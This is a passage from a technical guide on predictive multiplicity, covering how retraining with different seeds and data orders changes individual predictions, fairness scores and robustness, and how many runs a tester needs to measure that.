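Bhojanapalli and colleagues made one of the broader early measurements of disagreement between retrained networks. They trained networks ten times on each of five image collections, changing the starting weights, data order and augmentation each time. The networks are old now, but the results show that accuracy predicts disagreement poorly. The last column gives the upper limit on disagreement, which is twice the error rate.

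| Image collection | Accuracy | Average disagreement rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 94.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 76.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 73.3% | 26.8% | 53.5% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 78.1% |

The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks were about equally accurate, but the CIFAR-100 networks disagreed nearly twice as often. The iNaturalist networks made far more errors than the CIFAR-100 networks but disagreed about as often.

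Bhojanapalli and colleagues also split the disagreement by whether a model was right. On ImageNet, when one model classified an image correctly, another gave a different answer 5.9% of the time. When the first model was wrong, the second gave a different answer 44.8% of the time. Since the models were about equally accurate, these figures imply that one model was right and the other wrong in roughly nine of the 15.2 percentage points of disagreement. In the other six, the models gave different wrong answers. A tester whose model has many categories should count the two kinds of disagreement separately, because swapping one wrong answer for another may not matter to the user.

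They also checked whether the disagreement came from near-ties, as in the example of 49% and 51%. Their "surrogate churn" divides each model's probabilities by that model's highest probability, then takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models. It is 0.04 for the near-tie, which the ordinary disagreement rate counts as a full disagreement. If near-ties had caused most of the disagreement, surrogate churn would have been much lower than the disagreement rate. It was higher on all five collections, and on ImageNet it was 35%.

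In medicine, a model's scores often matter more than a final yes or no. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained a network called CheXNet 50 times to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in chest X-rays. They trained on 78,468 X-rays and tested on 22,433. The network had already learned from ordinary photographs, so every run started from nearly the same weights and only the order of the training images changed.

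Each X-ray and finding had 50 predicted probabilities. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the highest to the lowest averaged 2.45, which corresponds to a roughly 12-fold difference. The standard deviation averaged 54% of the mean prediction.

These relative measures look more alarming than the absolute ones because most of the probabilities were tiny. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was 1.2%, with a typical standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The highest prediction was typically about six times the lowest, but both were usually low. For infiltration, a more common finding, the average prediction was 17.2% and the standard deviation was 4.2 points, although the ratio was only about four. Reports should therefore always give the change in percentage points alongside the ratio. The ratio also tends to grow with the number of models, because each extra run can produce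 a new highest or lowest score.

Zech and colleagues also ranked each prediction against all the predictions for the same finding, which avoids the problem of tiny probabilities. The gap between an X-ray's lowest and highest rank averaged 43 percentiles. One patient's predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th percentile, about average, to the 95th. If a hospital used the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, that patient's place in the queue would depend heavily on the order of the training images. The study did not set decision thresholds, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses would have changed.

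These changes barely affected AUC, the usual performance measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. For most findings, the retrained models' AUCs fell within a range about 0.01 to 0.02 wide. AUC averages over a huge number of such comparisons, so one X-ray's rise in rank can offset another's fall. The runs shared their starting weights, so the experiment may have understated the variation from ordinary retraining.

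### Comparing the seed with the training data

Miller and Blume make a stronger claim than the other studies do, writing that for large networks, the seed alone can cause variation in individual predictions "comparable to that produced by resampling the entire training dataset". If that were generally true, a tester could learn most of what there is to know by changing only the seed. The detailed results in their appendix only partly support the claim.

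For their simulation, they generated artificial patients with five characteristics, three of which affected the outcome, so they knew each patient's true risk. They trained each type of model 100 times on new samples of patients, then another 100 times on one fixed sample with a different seed each time, and tested all the models on 10,000 other patients. Of the two neural networks, the smaller had one layer of 40 units before the output, and the larger had two layers of 180 units and about 34,000 weights. They also trained logistic regressions, both with a method that calculates the best weights directly from all the data and uses no randomness, and with stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch method they used for the networks. With 5,000 training cases, all the models were about 74% accurate.

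The table shows the average interval width, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%:

| Model | Training cases | New training data | New seed only | Seed width as a share of data width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 500 | 38.9 | 10.7 | 28% |
| Larger network | 500 | 49.1 | 13.7 | 28% |
| Logistic regression, batch by batch | 500 | 24.0 | 8.3 | 35% |
| Logistic regression, direct | 500 | 26.0 | 0 | 0% |
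| Smaller network | 5,000 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 54% |
| Larger network | 5,000 | 15.4 | 9.3 | 60% |
| Logistic regression, batch by batch | 5,000 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 92% |
| Logistic regression, direct | 5,000 | 8.1 | 0 | 0% |

With 500 training cases, "comparable" is too strong for the networks. New data moved their scores three and a half times as much as new seeds did, and the gap was wider in other risk groups. With 5,000 cases, the claim is more reasonable. In every risk group, changing the seed produced intervals 54% to 65% as wide as those from new data. But an interval 60% as wide corresponds to about 36% of the variance.

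The seed's share grew because extra data reduced the two kinds of variation at different rates. Ten times as many training cases cut the effect of new data to about a third, close to the reduction statistical theory predicts (a factor of the square root of ten, or 3.2). The larger network's variation between seeds fell only to two thirds. If this pattern continued, the seed would matter as much as the data, or more, for a lender with hundreds of thousands of records. The simulation doesn't include samples that large, and its seed results come from a single training sample of each size.

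Decisions followed a similar pattern. The threshold was about 53%, so patients with a true risk of 40–50% were close to it. For the larger network with 500 training cases, these patients' average flip rate was 0.40 with new data and 0.06 with new seeds. With 5,000 cases, the rates were 0.16 and 0.07. Decisions almost never changed for patients whose true risk was below 30% or above 70%.

The logistic regression results don't fully fit the paper's other main conclusion, that more flexible models are less stable. With 5,000 cases, changing the seed changed the scores of the logistic regression trained batch by batch more than it changed the scores of either network. This model has only six weights and a single best solution, so its training had presumably not reached that solution. A tester who sees large variation between seeds should check whether training has finished before attributing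 the variation to the size of the network.

A test that varies only the seed can also miss instability, as it would have for the directly calculated logistic regression. Changing the seed had no effect on this model, but with 500 training cases, new data moved its scores by 26 points.

### Which measures to report together

The average disagreement rate is a good first figure because it is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how disagreement is spread across applicants. A rate of 24% could mean that about 14% of the models are in the minority for every applicant. It could also mean that the models agree completely about half the applicants and are close to evenly split on the rest. A lender could send the applicants on whom the models are split to a loan officer, but in the first case there is no such group. Measuring ambiguity at two or more values of δ distinguishes the two cases. At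 δ = 0.25, ambiguity would be zero in the first and about 50% in the second.

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend the conflict ratio for individual cases and ambiguity for the whole dataset. A lender about to release a model should also report discrepancy, measured from that model, because it will probably replace the model eventually and will want to know how many customers the change could affect. If the scores affect prices or priorities, the report also needs interval widths in percentage points, listed separately for low, medium and high predicted risks. An average over all patients would have hidden the wide intervals of the high-risk heart attack patients.

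Ganesh and colleagues note that discrepancy, the range of scores and Rashomon capacity, like ambiguity at δ = 0, can only stay the same or rise as the tester adds models to the comparable set. Flip rates, conflict ratios and ambiguity at higher values of δ can rise or fall. A conflict ratio of zero may mean that the case is clear, or that the tester trained too few models, or models that were too alike, to find one that disagreed.

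The tester should also calculate the measures for separate groups of people, because a single figure for the whole dataset can hide differences between them. In data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African American defendants would get a different prediction from at least one comparable model, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

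## Deciding how many models to retrain

How many models to retrain depends on what the lender wants to know. About ten retraining runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary from one model to another, while showing that hardly any model would refuse a particular applicant takes about 60. Scoring more applicants can't replace additional runs, because it only gives more information about the models already trained. If ten models each score 10,000 applicants, the lender has 100,000 predictions but still only ten training runs.

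### How well a few runs measure the spread

Suppose several retrained models give an applicant risk scores with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Another set of models from the same pipeline would give a somewhat different figure. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chi-square distribution (which describes sums of squared draws from such a curve) gives a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation:

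lower limit = s × √((n − 1) ÷ 97.5th percentile)

upper limit = s × √((n − 1) ÷ 2.5th percentile)

Here s is the measured standard deviation, n is the number of runs, and the percentiles come from the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten runs the percentiles are 19.02 and 2.70, so the limits are √(9 ÷ 19.02) = 0.69 and √(9 ÷ 2.70) = 1.83 times s.

| Runs | True value as a multiple of the estimate | If the estimate is 2 points |
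|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

With three runs, a very unstable score can look steady. Ten runs remove most of that risk, and after 20 the estimate improves slowly. The same interval applies to any measure that has one value per run, such as accuracy. Averaging the spread over many applicants makes it more precise, but only if their scores vary independently, because a run that raises every score together still counts as one observation.

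Assuming a bell curve is reasonable for some models but not for others. Coakley and Gundersen tested 122 distributions of accuracy or forecasting error, each from 100 seeds, and 71 departed from a bell curve. Of these, 39 departed by a large amount, and 37 of those 39 came from time-series forecasting models. For forecasting models, the interval is therefore a rough guide, since a few extreme runs can make the true uncertainty much wider.

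### What agreement about one applicant proves

If ten models all approve an applicant, the conflict ratio is zero, but some models from the same pipeline might still refuse. If a share q of all possible models would refuse, the chance that B models all approve is (1 − q) to the power of B. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share of dissent that is still compatible with unanimity at 95% confidence:

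largest compatible share = 1 − 0.05^(1/B)

| Models, all in agreement | Largest compatible share of dissenting models | Chance of unanimity if 10% would dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

For more than about 20 models, dividing three by the number of models gives nearly the same limit. The last column shows why ambiguity at δ = 0 keeps rising as the tester adds models. If 1,000 applicants each have a 10% share of dissenting models, ten models will all agree on about 350 of the applicants on average.

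A split vote is just as imprecise. In the earlier example with five applicants, three of ten models refused applicant C. The exact 95% interval for the share of models that would refuse C is 7% to 65%, so it's possible that most models from that pipeline would refuse C. If 30 of 100 models had refused, the interval would be 21% to 40%. Ten models are enough to find a group of applicants with unstable decisions, but not to rank applicants within that group reliably.

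### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Ten models form 45 pairs, and each model belongs to nine of them, so one odd model changes nine disagreement rates at once. The 45 rates are therefore not independent, and at worst they give no more information than the rates from five pairs with no models in common.

Suppose nine models disagree with each other on 6% of applicants, while the tenth disagrees with each of them on 16%. The average over all pairs is 8%. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The jackknife, a method that leaves out one model at a time, gives a more honest figure:

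standard error = √((B − 1) ÷ B × sum of squared deviations of the B averages from their mean)

The average disagreement rate is 6.0% when the odd model is left out and 8.2% when any one of the others is. These ten leave-one-out averages give a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, more than three times the naive figure.

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) make the same mistake in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a paper about the dangers of relying on single training runs. They retrained three systems that detect cancer in scans, two of them seven times and one ten times. For each system, they compared every pair of runs in both directions, and they treated the 174 comparisons as independent trials when they calculated a confidence interval. The comparisons came from 87 distinct pairs of 24 trained models, so the true interval must be wider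 than the one they report. The overlap doesn't bias the average.

### Separating the runs from the test cases

A measured disagreement rate also depends on which applicants are in the test set. To estimate this part of the error, the tester divides the standard deviation of the applicants' flip rates by the square root of the number of applicants. If the standard deviation is 16 points across 1,000 applicants, the result is 0.5 points. Combining this with the 2.0 points from the jackknife gives √(2.0² + 0.5²), or about 2.1. This slightly overstates the total, because each figure includes a little of the error measured by the other. Training 40 models would roughly halve the error, but testing 10,000 applicants would hardly reduce it.

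With accuracy, a small test set can create differences between runs that are equally good. Two models that disagree on 10% of 1,000 applicants give different decisions in 100 cases, and exactly one model is right in each. If the models are equally accurate in the long run, chance determines how those 100 cases split between them. For yes-or-no decisions, this adds the following amount to the variance of accuracy between runs:

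variance from the test set = average disagreement rate ÷ (2 × number of test cases)

The noise variance of each measured accuracy is 0.10 ÷ 2,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the variance between runs is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 squared points, so the runs' long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* applies established statistical methods to evaluations in which both the training settings and the data vary, including cases where a change of setting matters more for some inputs than for others.

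Many developers calculate only the error that comes from the choice of test cases, usually with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test cases many times and recalculates the difference between two models. Bosma and colleagues tried this on runs of the same pipeline, so there was no difference in training method to detect. A valid comparison of training methods should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of such cases, but the bootstrap did so in 15%. It gave a p-value below 0.001 in 1.7% of cases, 17 times as often as it should. One trained model may well have been better than the other, as the bootstrap indicated, but the bootstrap could not show that retraining would give the same result.

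They recommend a permutation test. The tester pools the results of both pipelines' runs, shuffles them between the two groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original groups. In simulations with ten runs per pipeline, this test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 4.7% of comparisons. The simulations used random draws instead of trained models because training on that scale would have cost too much.

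A lender can use the same test to check whether a change to its pipeline helped, but it needs enough runs. Six results, three from each pipeline, can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value is 5% even if all three new runs beat all three old ones. With five runs each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.4%. Bosma and colleagues suggest five to ten runs per pipeline.

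They also argue that a hospital choosing a system for daily use should care about the performance of the model it will use, and that the stability of the training method may not matter. That is true of accuracy, since the hospital can test the model it has. But a patient whose diagnosis would have been different after another training run still has a reason to object, and some of the hospital's diagnoses could change when it retrains the model.

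### Reporting only the best seed

A developer who trains several models and reports the best one gives a figure that the pipeline will usually fail to reach again. Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, trained a network to find the parasite that causes Chagas disease in photographs of mouse blood. They used five seeds:

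| Seed | AUC | Share of infected images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.961 | 88.2% |
| 416 | 0.946 | 88.5% |
| 42 | 0.929 | 80.3% |
| 2024 | 0.918 | 79.6% |
| 7 | 0.916 | 80.7% |
| Mean | 0.934 | 83.5% |

The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.019. Lee and colleagues publish all five results and call the mean their estimate of expected performance, which is better than common practice. However, their detailed analyses all use the model from seed 69, which they picked because it had the highest AUC on the test set. The seed 69 model missed 33 of the 279 infected images, while the seed 2024 model missed 57.

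The choice of seed also changes how the network compares with an earlier method for the same photographs. The best run beats the earlier method on five of six measures, but the five-seed mean beats it on only two, precision and specificity. The mean AUC is lower than the earlier method's (0.934 against 0.942). The comparison is rough because the earlier method classified individual objects and the new one classifies whole images.

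A confidence interval for the best run doesn't correct for having selected that run. For seed 69, the best of five, resampling the test images gave an interval of 0.940 to 0.978, which excludes the mean score across all five seeds. The interval accounts for variation in the test images but not for variation between seeds.

Luck alone explains most of the gap. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of 100 about 2.5. For this network, the expected best result is therefore about 0.956 from five seeds and 0.982 from 100, with the same pipeline. A lender may still release the best of several models if it chooses the model on one set of cases and measures its accuracy on another.

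Comparisons based on a single seed are fragile for the same reason. Lee and colleagues removed one part of their network and retrained it with one seed, and the AUC fell by 0.012. They note that this is less than the spread between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size at the usual 5% level, the rule of thumb is:

runs per pipeline ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference)²

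With a standard deviation of 0.019 and a difference of 0.012, each version would need about 40 runs.

Competitions often rank entries on one run each. Bosma and colleagues simulated what would happen if every entrant in a prostate cancer detection challenge retrained its system, assuming that each system's performance varied between training runs as much as their own system's did. In the simulation, the original winner came first again only 38% of the time.

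### Finding rare bad runs

Most developers who retrain use three to ten seeds, which is too few to reveal how bad an unlucky run can be. Coakley and Gundersen's 186 experiments, with 18,600 runs in total, were large enough to find such runs. They counted a result as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of the results by more than 1.5 times the width of that range. Image classifiers trained from scratch averaged 1.0 outliers with poor performance per 100 runs, and forecasting models averaged 2.8.

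At the rate for forecasting models, ten runs have about a 75% chance of containing no such outlier. A tester would need about 105 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Good average performance does not justify training fewer models. More accurate forecasting models tended to vary less, but the study found no reliable link between accuracy and stability among image classifiers. The study measured only overall performance, not individual predictions.

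### Choosing a number

| What the lender wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the pipeline is badly unstable | 5 |
| The average disagreement rate, or the spread of scores to within a factor of about two | 10 to 20 |
| That fewer than 10% of models would dissent about an applicant | 30, all in agreement |
| That fewer than 5% would | 59, all in agreement |
| The central 95% of an applicant's scores | 100 or more |
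| Whether about one run in 35 goes unusually badly | About 105 |

These numbers count only models in the comparable set, except in the last row, where the poor runs are what matters. They apply only if the runs vary everything the lender wants to test. A few hundred varied models can reveal more conflict than thousands trained on the same data, as the experiments with bootstrapped trees showed.

A tester can also train in stages, starting with ten models and adding more until the standard error is small enough. The stopping rule should depend on the standard error because a tester who stops as soon as the disagreement rate falls below an acceptable level will sometimes stop when the rate is low only by chance.

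Retraining a small credit network 100 times may be feasible, but the computing time quickly becomes prohibitive for large systems. Bosma and colleagues' prostate and pancreas systems each combined five networks and took about 180 hours to train on one graphics chip, so 59 runs of one system would take more than 10,000 hours.

### Cheaper estimates and what they miss

Training each model for fewer epochs takes less compute, but it tests a different pipeline. When Coakley and Gundersen trained a 20-layer image network with 100 seeds, the accuracies spanned 11.0 percentage points after ten epochs, 1.5 points after 100 and 1.2 points after 200. A tester who stopped at ten epochs would have greatly overestimated how much the finished model varies.

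Another option is to retrain only the last stage. Many developers start from a large network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, and in some experiments they left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added weights. Retraining only the last stage is a fair test for a lender that will always start from the same downloaded network, but it misses part of the variation if the lender trains the large network itself or expects to switch to another. It is safest to repeat every stage that the lender would repeat when it next updates the model.

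Banerjee and colleagues also propose a way to get more out of a few models. Their consistency score for a case is:

consistency = distance of the average score from 0.5 − average change in the models' scores when the input changes slightly

Suppose three models give an applicant scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The average, 0.75, is 0.25 above the threshold of 0.50. If small changes to the input move each model's score by 0.05 on average, the consistency is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The lender sends cases with low consistency to a human reviewer.

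For each task, they trained a pool of 100 models and drew 500 groups each of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 models from it. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the check failed to flag about 40% of the wrong answers with one model, 25% with three and 15% with the full pool. The first two extra models brought more than half of that improvement, and going beyond about ten made little difference. Because the groups were drawn from the pool they were compared with, the larger ones were bound to resemble it. The result also concerns the average prediction, which ten models can estimate well even when they are too few to measure the spread. Models that agree can all be wrong, as Banerjee and colleagues stress, so a high score doesn't make a decision correct.

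The method that uses the least compute needs only one trained model. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) switches off random units in the trained model or multiplies its weights by random numbers close to one. Each random draw gives a slightly different model, and the tester keeps those within the performance tolerance. On six financial and medical datasets, producing a model this way was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining, excluding the time to train the first model.

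These altered models usually disagreed more than retrained models did at the same tolerance. The paper treats this as an advantage, because it brings the estimate closer to the figure for the full comparable set. As with the full search for linear models, the drawback is that the lender's own pipeline might almost never produce some of these models. With larger image networks, the method can also miss variety that retraining reveals, because it may find only models close to the one it started from. The paper suggests retraining a few models and then applying dropout to each. This makes sense as a search for unstable cases, but it can't replace the counts in the table above, because 100 variations on one trained model are still one retraining run.

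The trimming-level test checks whether a particular model is typical of its pipeline. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases at or below that score under the new model with the average share under several retrained models, then takes the largest gap. With 1,000 cases on each side, a gap of about 6 percentage points counts as a difference at the 5% level. With 10,000 cases, about 2 points is enough, so on a large test set the test will detect differences too small to matter.

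The trimming level is the smallest share of the new model's test cases that the tester must discount before the test stops finding a difference. A level near zero means the model's scores are distributed much like the group's. The tester must score the new model and the group on separate halves of the test set. Banerjee and colleagues also use the trimming level to decide how many runs to combine by checking how closely the average of a small group of models matches the wider collection.

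An earlier version of the work, *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, found that models could have similar accuracy and disagreement rates but different distributions of scores. Models can also have the same distribution of scores but disagree about individual applicants, which is a serious limitation for a lender. If one model scores Anna at 10% and Ben at 40%, and another scores Anna at 40% and Ben at 10%, the two distributions are identical. The trimming level would be zero, although each applicant's decision might depend on which model the lender used.

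## Choosing the cases to test on

Comparing even 100 retrained models reveals little if the test includes only cases where they are bound to agree. An ordinary test set contains few of the unusual cases on which their outputs would differ.

Suppose the two models from earlier, one relying on income and the other on savings, disagree about an applicant exactly when income and savings suggest opposite decisions. If such applicants make up only 1% of the lender's past applicants, the models' accuracies on past applicants can differ by at most one percentage point. The lender then starts advertising to recent graduates, many of whom have good salaries and no savings, and their share rises to 30%. One model could now be up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the other.

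A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to differ from the ordinary test set in a way that matters when the model is used. For example, a lender planning to advertise to recent graduates could first build a stress test from applications by recent graduates.

### The underspecification protocol

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to find out which aspects of a model's behaviour its training pipeline leaves to chance. Their protocol has four steps:

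1. Train several models that differ only in the random seed.
2. Confirm that they perform about equally well on ordinary held-out data.
3. Run all of them on the stress tests.
4. Compare the spread between models on each stress test with the spread on ordinary data.

If retrained models' scores vary much more on a stress test than on the ordinary test, ordinary accuracy doesn't determine the behaviour that the stress test measures. The stress tests are of three kinds. The first measures performance separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. The second uses shifted data, which differ from the training data as a whole, such as images from a new camera. The third, called contrastive, uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as two sentences identical except for "he" and "she", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

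D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, summarise the case studies. The seed mattered in every field they tried:

| Task | What the stress test examined | What depended on the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded images | Accuracy on the degraded images |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Images from a type of camera absent from the training data | Performance on the new camera |
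| Identifying skin conditions | Patients with different skin types | Accuracy for particular skin types |
| Predicting acute kidney injury from health records | Signals from the hospital's routines and from the patient's body | How much the model relied on each |
| Language tasks | Associations between gender and occupation | How much the model relied on them |
| Predicting disease from genes | Different patient populations | How well predictions carried over |

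For the photographs, they trained 50 networks on ImageNet. The networks performed almost equally well on the ordinary test images, but their performance on some kinds of degraded image varied by orders of magnitude more. A network that did well on one kind of degradation could do badly on another, so a good result on pixelated images doesn't show that a model can handle blurred ones. The problem remained when they started from a larger network already trained on 300 million images.

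A wide spread in scores points to a different problem than a low average. If every retrained model does badly on the new camera, the training data probably lack something the task needs. If some do well and others badly, the pipeline can produce a suitable model, but ordinary testing cannot show which one it is.

### Allowing for small stress tests

Stress tests are often much smaller than ordinary test sets, and accuracy on a small set varies more by chance. A tester who ignores this may blame the seed for noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a correction that extends the earlier one for yes-or-no decisions to any number of answers:

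real variance between models = n ÷ (n − 1) × (variance of measured accuracy − average of p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Chance alone gives the models' accuracy a standard deviation of √(average of p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of test cases and p is the share of models that get a particular case wrong. Suppose the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05 on 10,000 ordinary applicants and 0.08 on a stress test with 400. The standard deviation is then √(0.05 ÷ 10,000) = 0.22 percentage points on the ordinary set and √(0.08 ÷ 400) = 1.4 points on the stress test. Accuracy would vary about six times as much on the stress test even if all the models were equally good on each set.

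The correction can remove nearly all the apparent variation on ordinary data. Jordan trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 60,000 times. Measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but the real differences between models had a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points. When he split the test images in half, the models that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

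Real differences remained on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation of their accuracy at 0.034 points on the ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The spread on sketches is more than seven times as large, but a quarter of a point may not matter to a user.

### One hundred language classifiers

An earlier experiment had shown that models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy could behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and further trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

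On the ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a set of sentence pairs called HANS, designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. The second sentence never follows from the first in these examples:

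| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the pilot. | The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge near the pilot called the nurse. | The nurse called the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The nurses called the judge and the pilot. | The judge called the pilot. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The pilot was helped by the nurse. | The pilot helped the nurse. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

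Guessing would have been right half the time. In the first row, some models had at least partly learned that word order matters and others had not learned it at all, but their scores on the ordinary test were nearly the same. In the last row, the models barely differ because all of them failed. A tester who looked only for variation would have called that behaviour stable, so a report on a stress test should include the average score as well as the spread.

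McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training landscape contained many equally attractive low points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 models that supports the idea that they had settled in different valleys. Dividing the models by valley gave essentially the same two groups as dividing them by accuracy on these shortcut examples. The 100 models may understate the variation from full retraining, because they all started from the same BERT weights.

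### Proofs of robustness

The seed can also decide whether a model withstands small changes to its input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used software that tries to prove that no change to an image, up to a set size for each pixel, can alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. They trained ten small networks with different seeds to read handwritten digits and ten more to detect frost in pictures of Mars, then tested each network on 100 images. They also compared the results on two halves of those images:

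| Images | Largest change per pixel | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

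The accuracies had standard deviations of only 0.057 points for the digits and 0.198 for Mars, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed accuracy on the test set. This stopping rule doesn't explain the larger spread in robustness for the digits. With 100 images and independent results, chance could account for a standard deviation of at most five points.

The Mars results are weaker. At a change of 0.0006, chance could produce up to 4.9 of the 5.9 points, which fits the low correlation between the two halves. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. Their data make that a reasonable worry for Mars but not for the digits, where networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The software had a five-minute limit per image, so a failed proof doesn't show that a harmful change exists.

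The size of the change also matters. Every network will pass if the change is tiny and fail if it is large. The spread for the digits was widest at sizes in between, where about half the proofs succeeded, so a tester who tries only one size can easily miss the variation.

### Small groups and fairness scores

A low overall disagreement rate can hide very unstable decisions about a small group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and two models disagree on 40% of them and 1% of everyone else. That makes 200 disagreements about self-employed applicants and 95 about the rest. The overall rate is just under 3%, but the self-employed, who are 5% of applicants, account for about two thirds of the disagreements.

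Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found a milder version of this pattern in US census data. They trained small networks to predict whether people had high incomes. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data. After overall performance had levelled off, further training changed the predictions for almost twice as large a share of these women as of any other group.

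Instability in a small group makes fairness scores unstable too. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues mainly used average odds, which compares error patterns between two groups:

average odds = (gap in true positive rates + gap in false positive rates) ÷ 2

Suppose approval is the positive decision for a lender's model. The model approves 80% of the men who would repay and 74% of the women who would repay, a gap of 6 points. It also approves 20% of the men who would default and 16% of the women who would default, a gap of 4 points. The score is the average of the two gaps, 5 points, and a score of zero would mean no gap. If the test set contains only 50 women who would default, changing the decision for one of them moves the women's false positive rate by two points.

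Across 50 retraining runs, this score varied much more than overall performance, mainly because of the order of the training data. Changing only the starting weights had little effect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the opposite when they counted individual disagreements between image classifiers, so a tester who wants both measures has to vary both the data order and the starting weights.

The last few batches of training had the most influence. One more epoch with the data in a carefully chosen order could narrow or widen the gap between groups, with little effect on overall performance. A developer could therefore try seeds until one gave a good fairness score, just as they could for accuracy.

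Because the order matters so much, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues suggest measuring the fairness score after each late epoch of a single run instead of retraining. In their census experiment, the scores from one run had nearly the same distribution as the scores from 200 runs. This could save a lot of computing, but it may not work if the learning rate falls close to zero, because the last epochs then hardly change the model. The fairness scores also don't show whether individual decisions vary as much within a run as between runs.

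The same problem occurs in larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times from the same starting weights, with a different seed each time. On audiobook recordings like those used in training, the share of words the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, which has recordings from a much wider range of speakers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best result on audiobooks had the worst result on Common Voice.

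They also tested the models on recordings labelled by the speaker's ethnicity. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual 95% interval for one trained model, calculated by resampling the test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for their fairness score became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed.

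Their main fairness measure is the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. It had a standard deviation of 0.108 between seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve, two single runs of the same pipeline will differ by less than this amount 95% of the time:

smallest difference worth interpreting = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation between seeds

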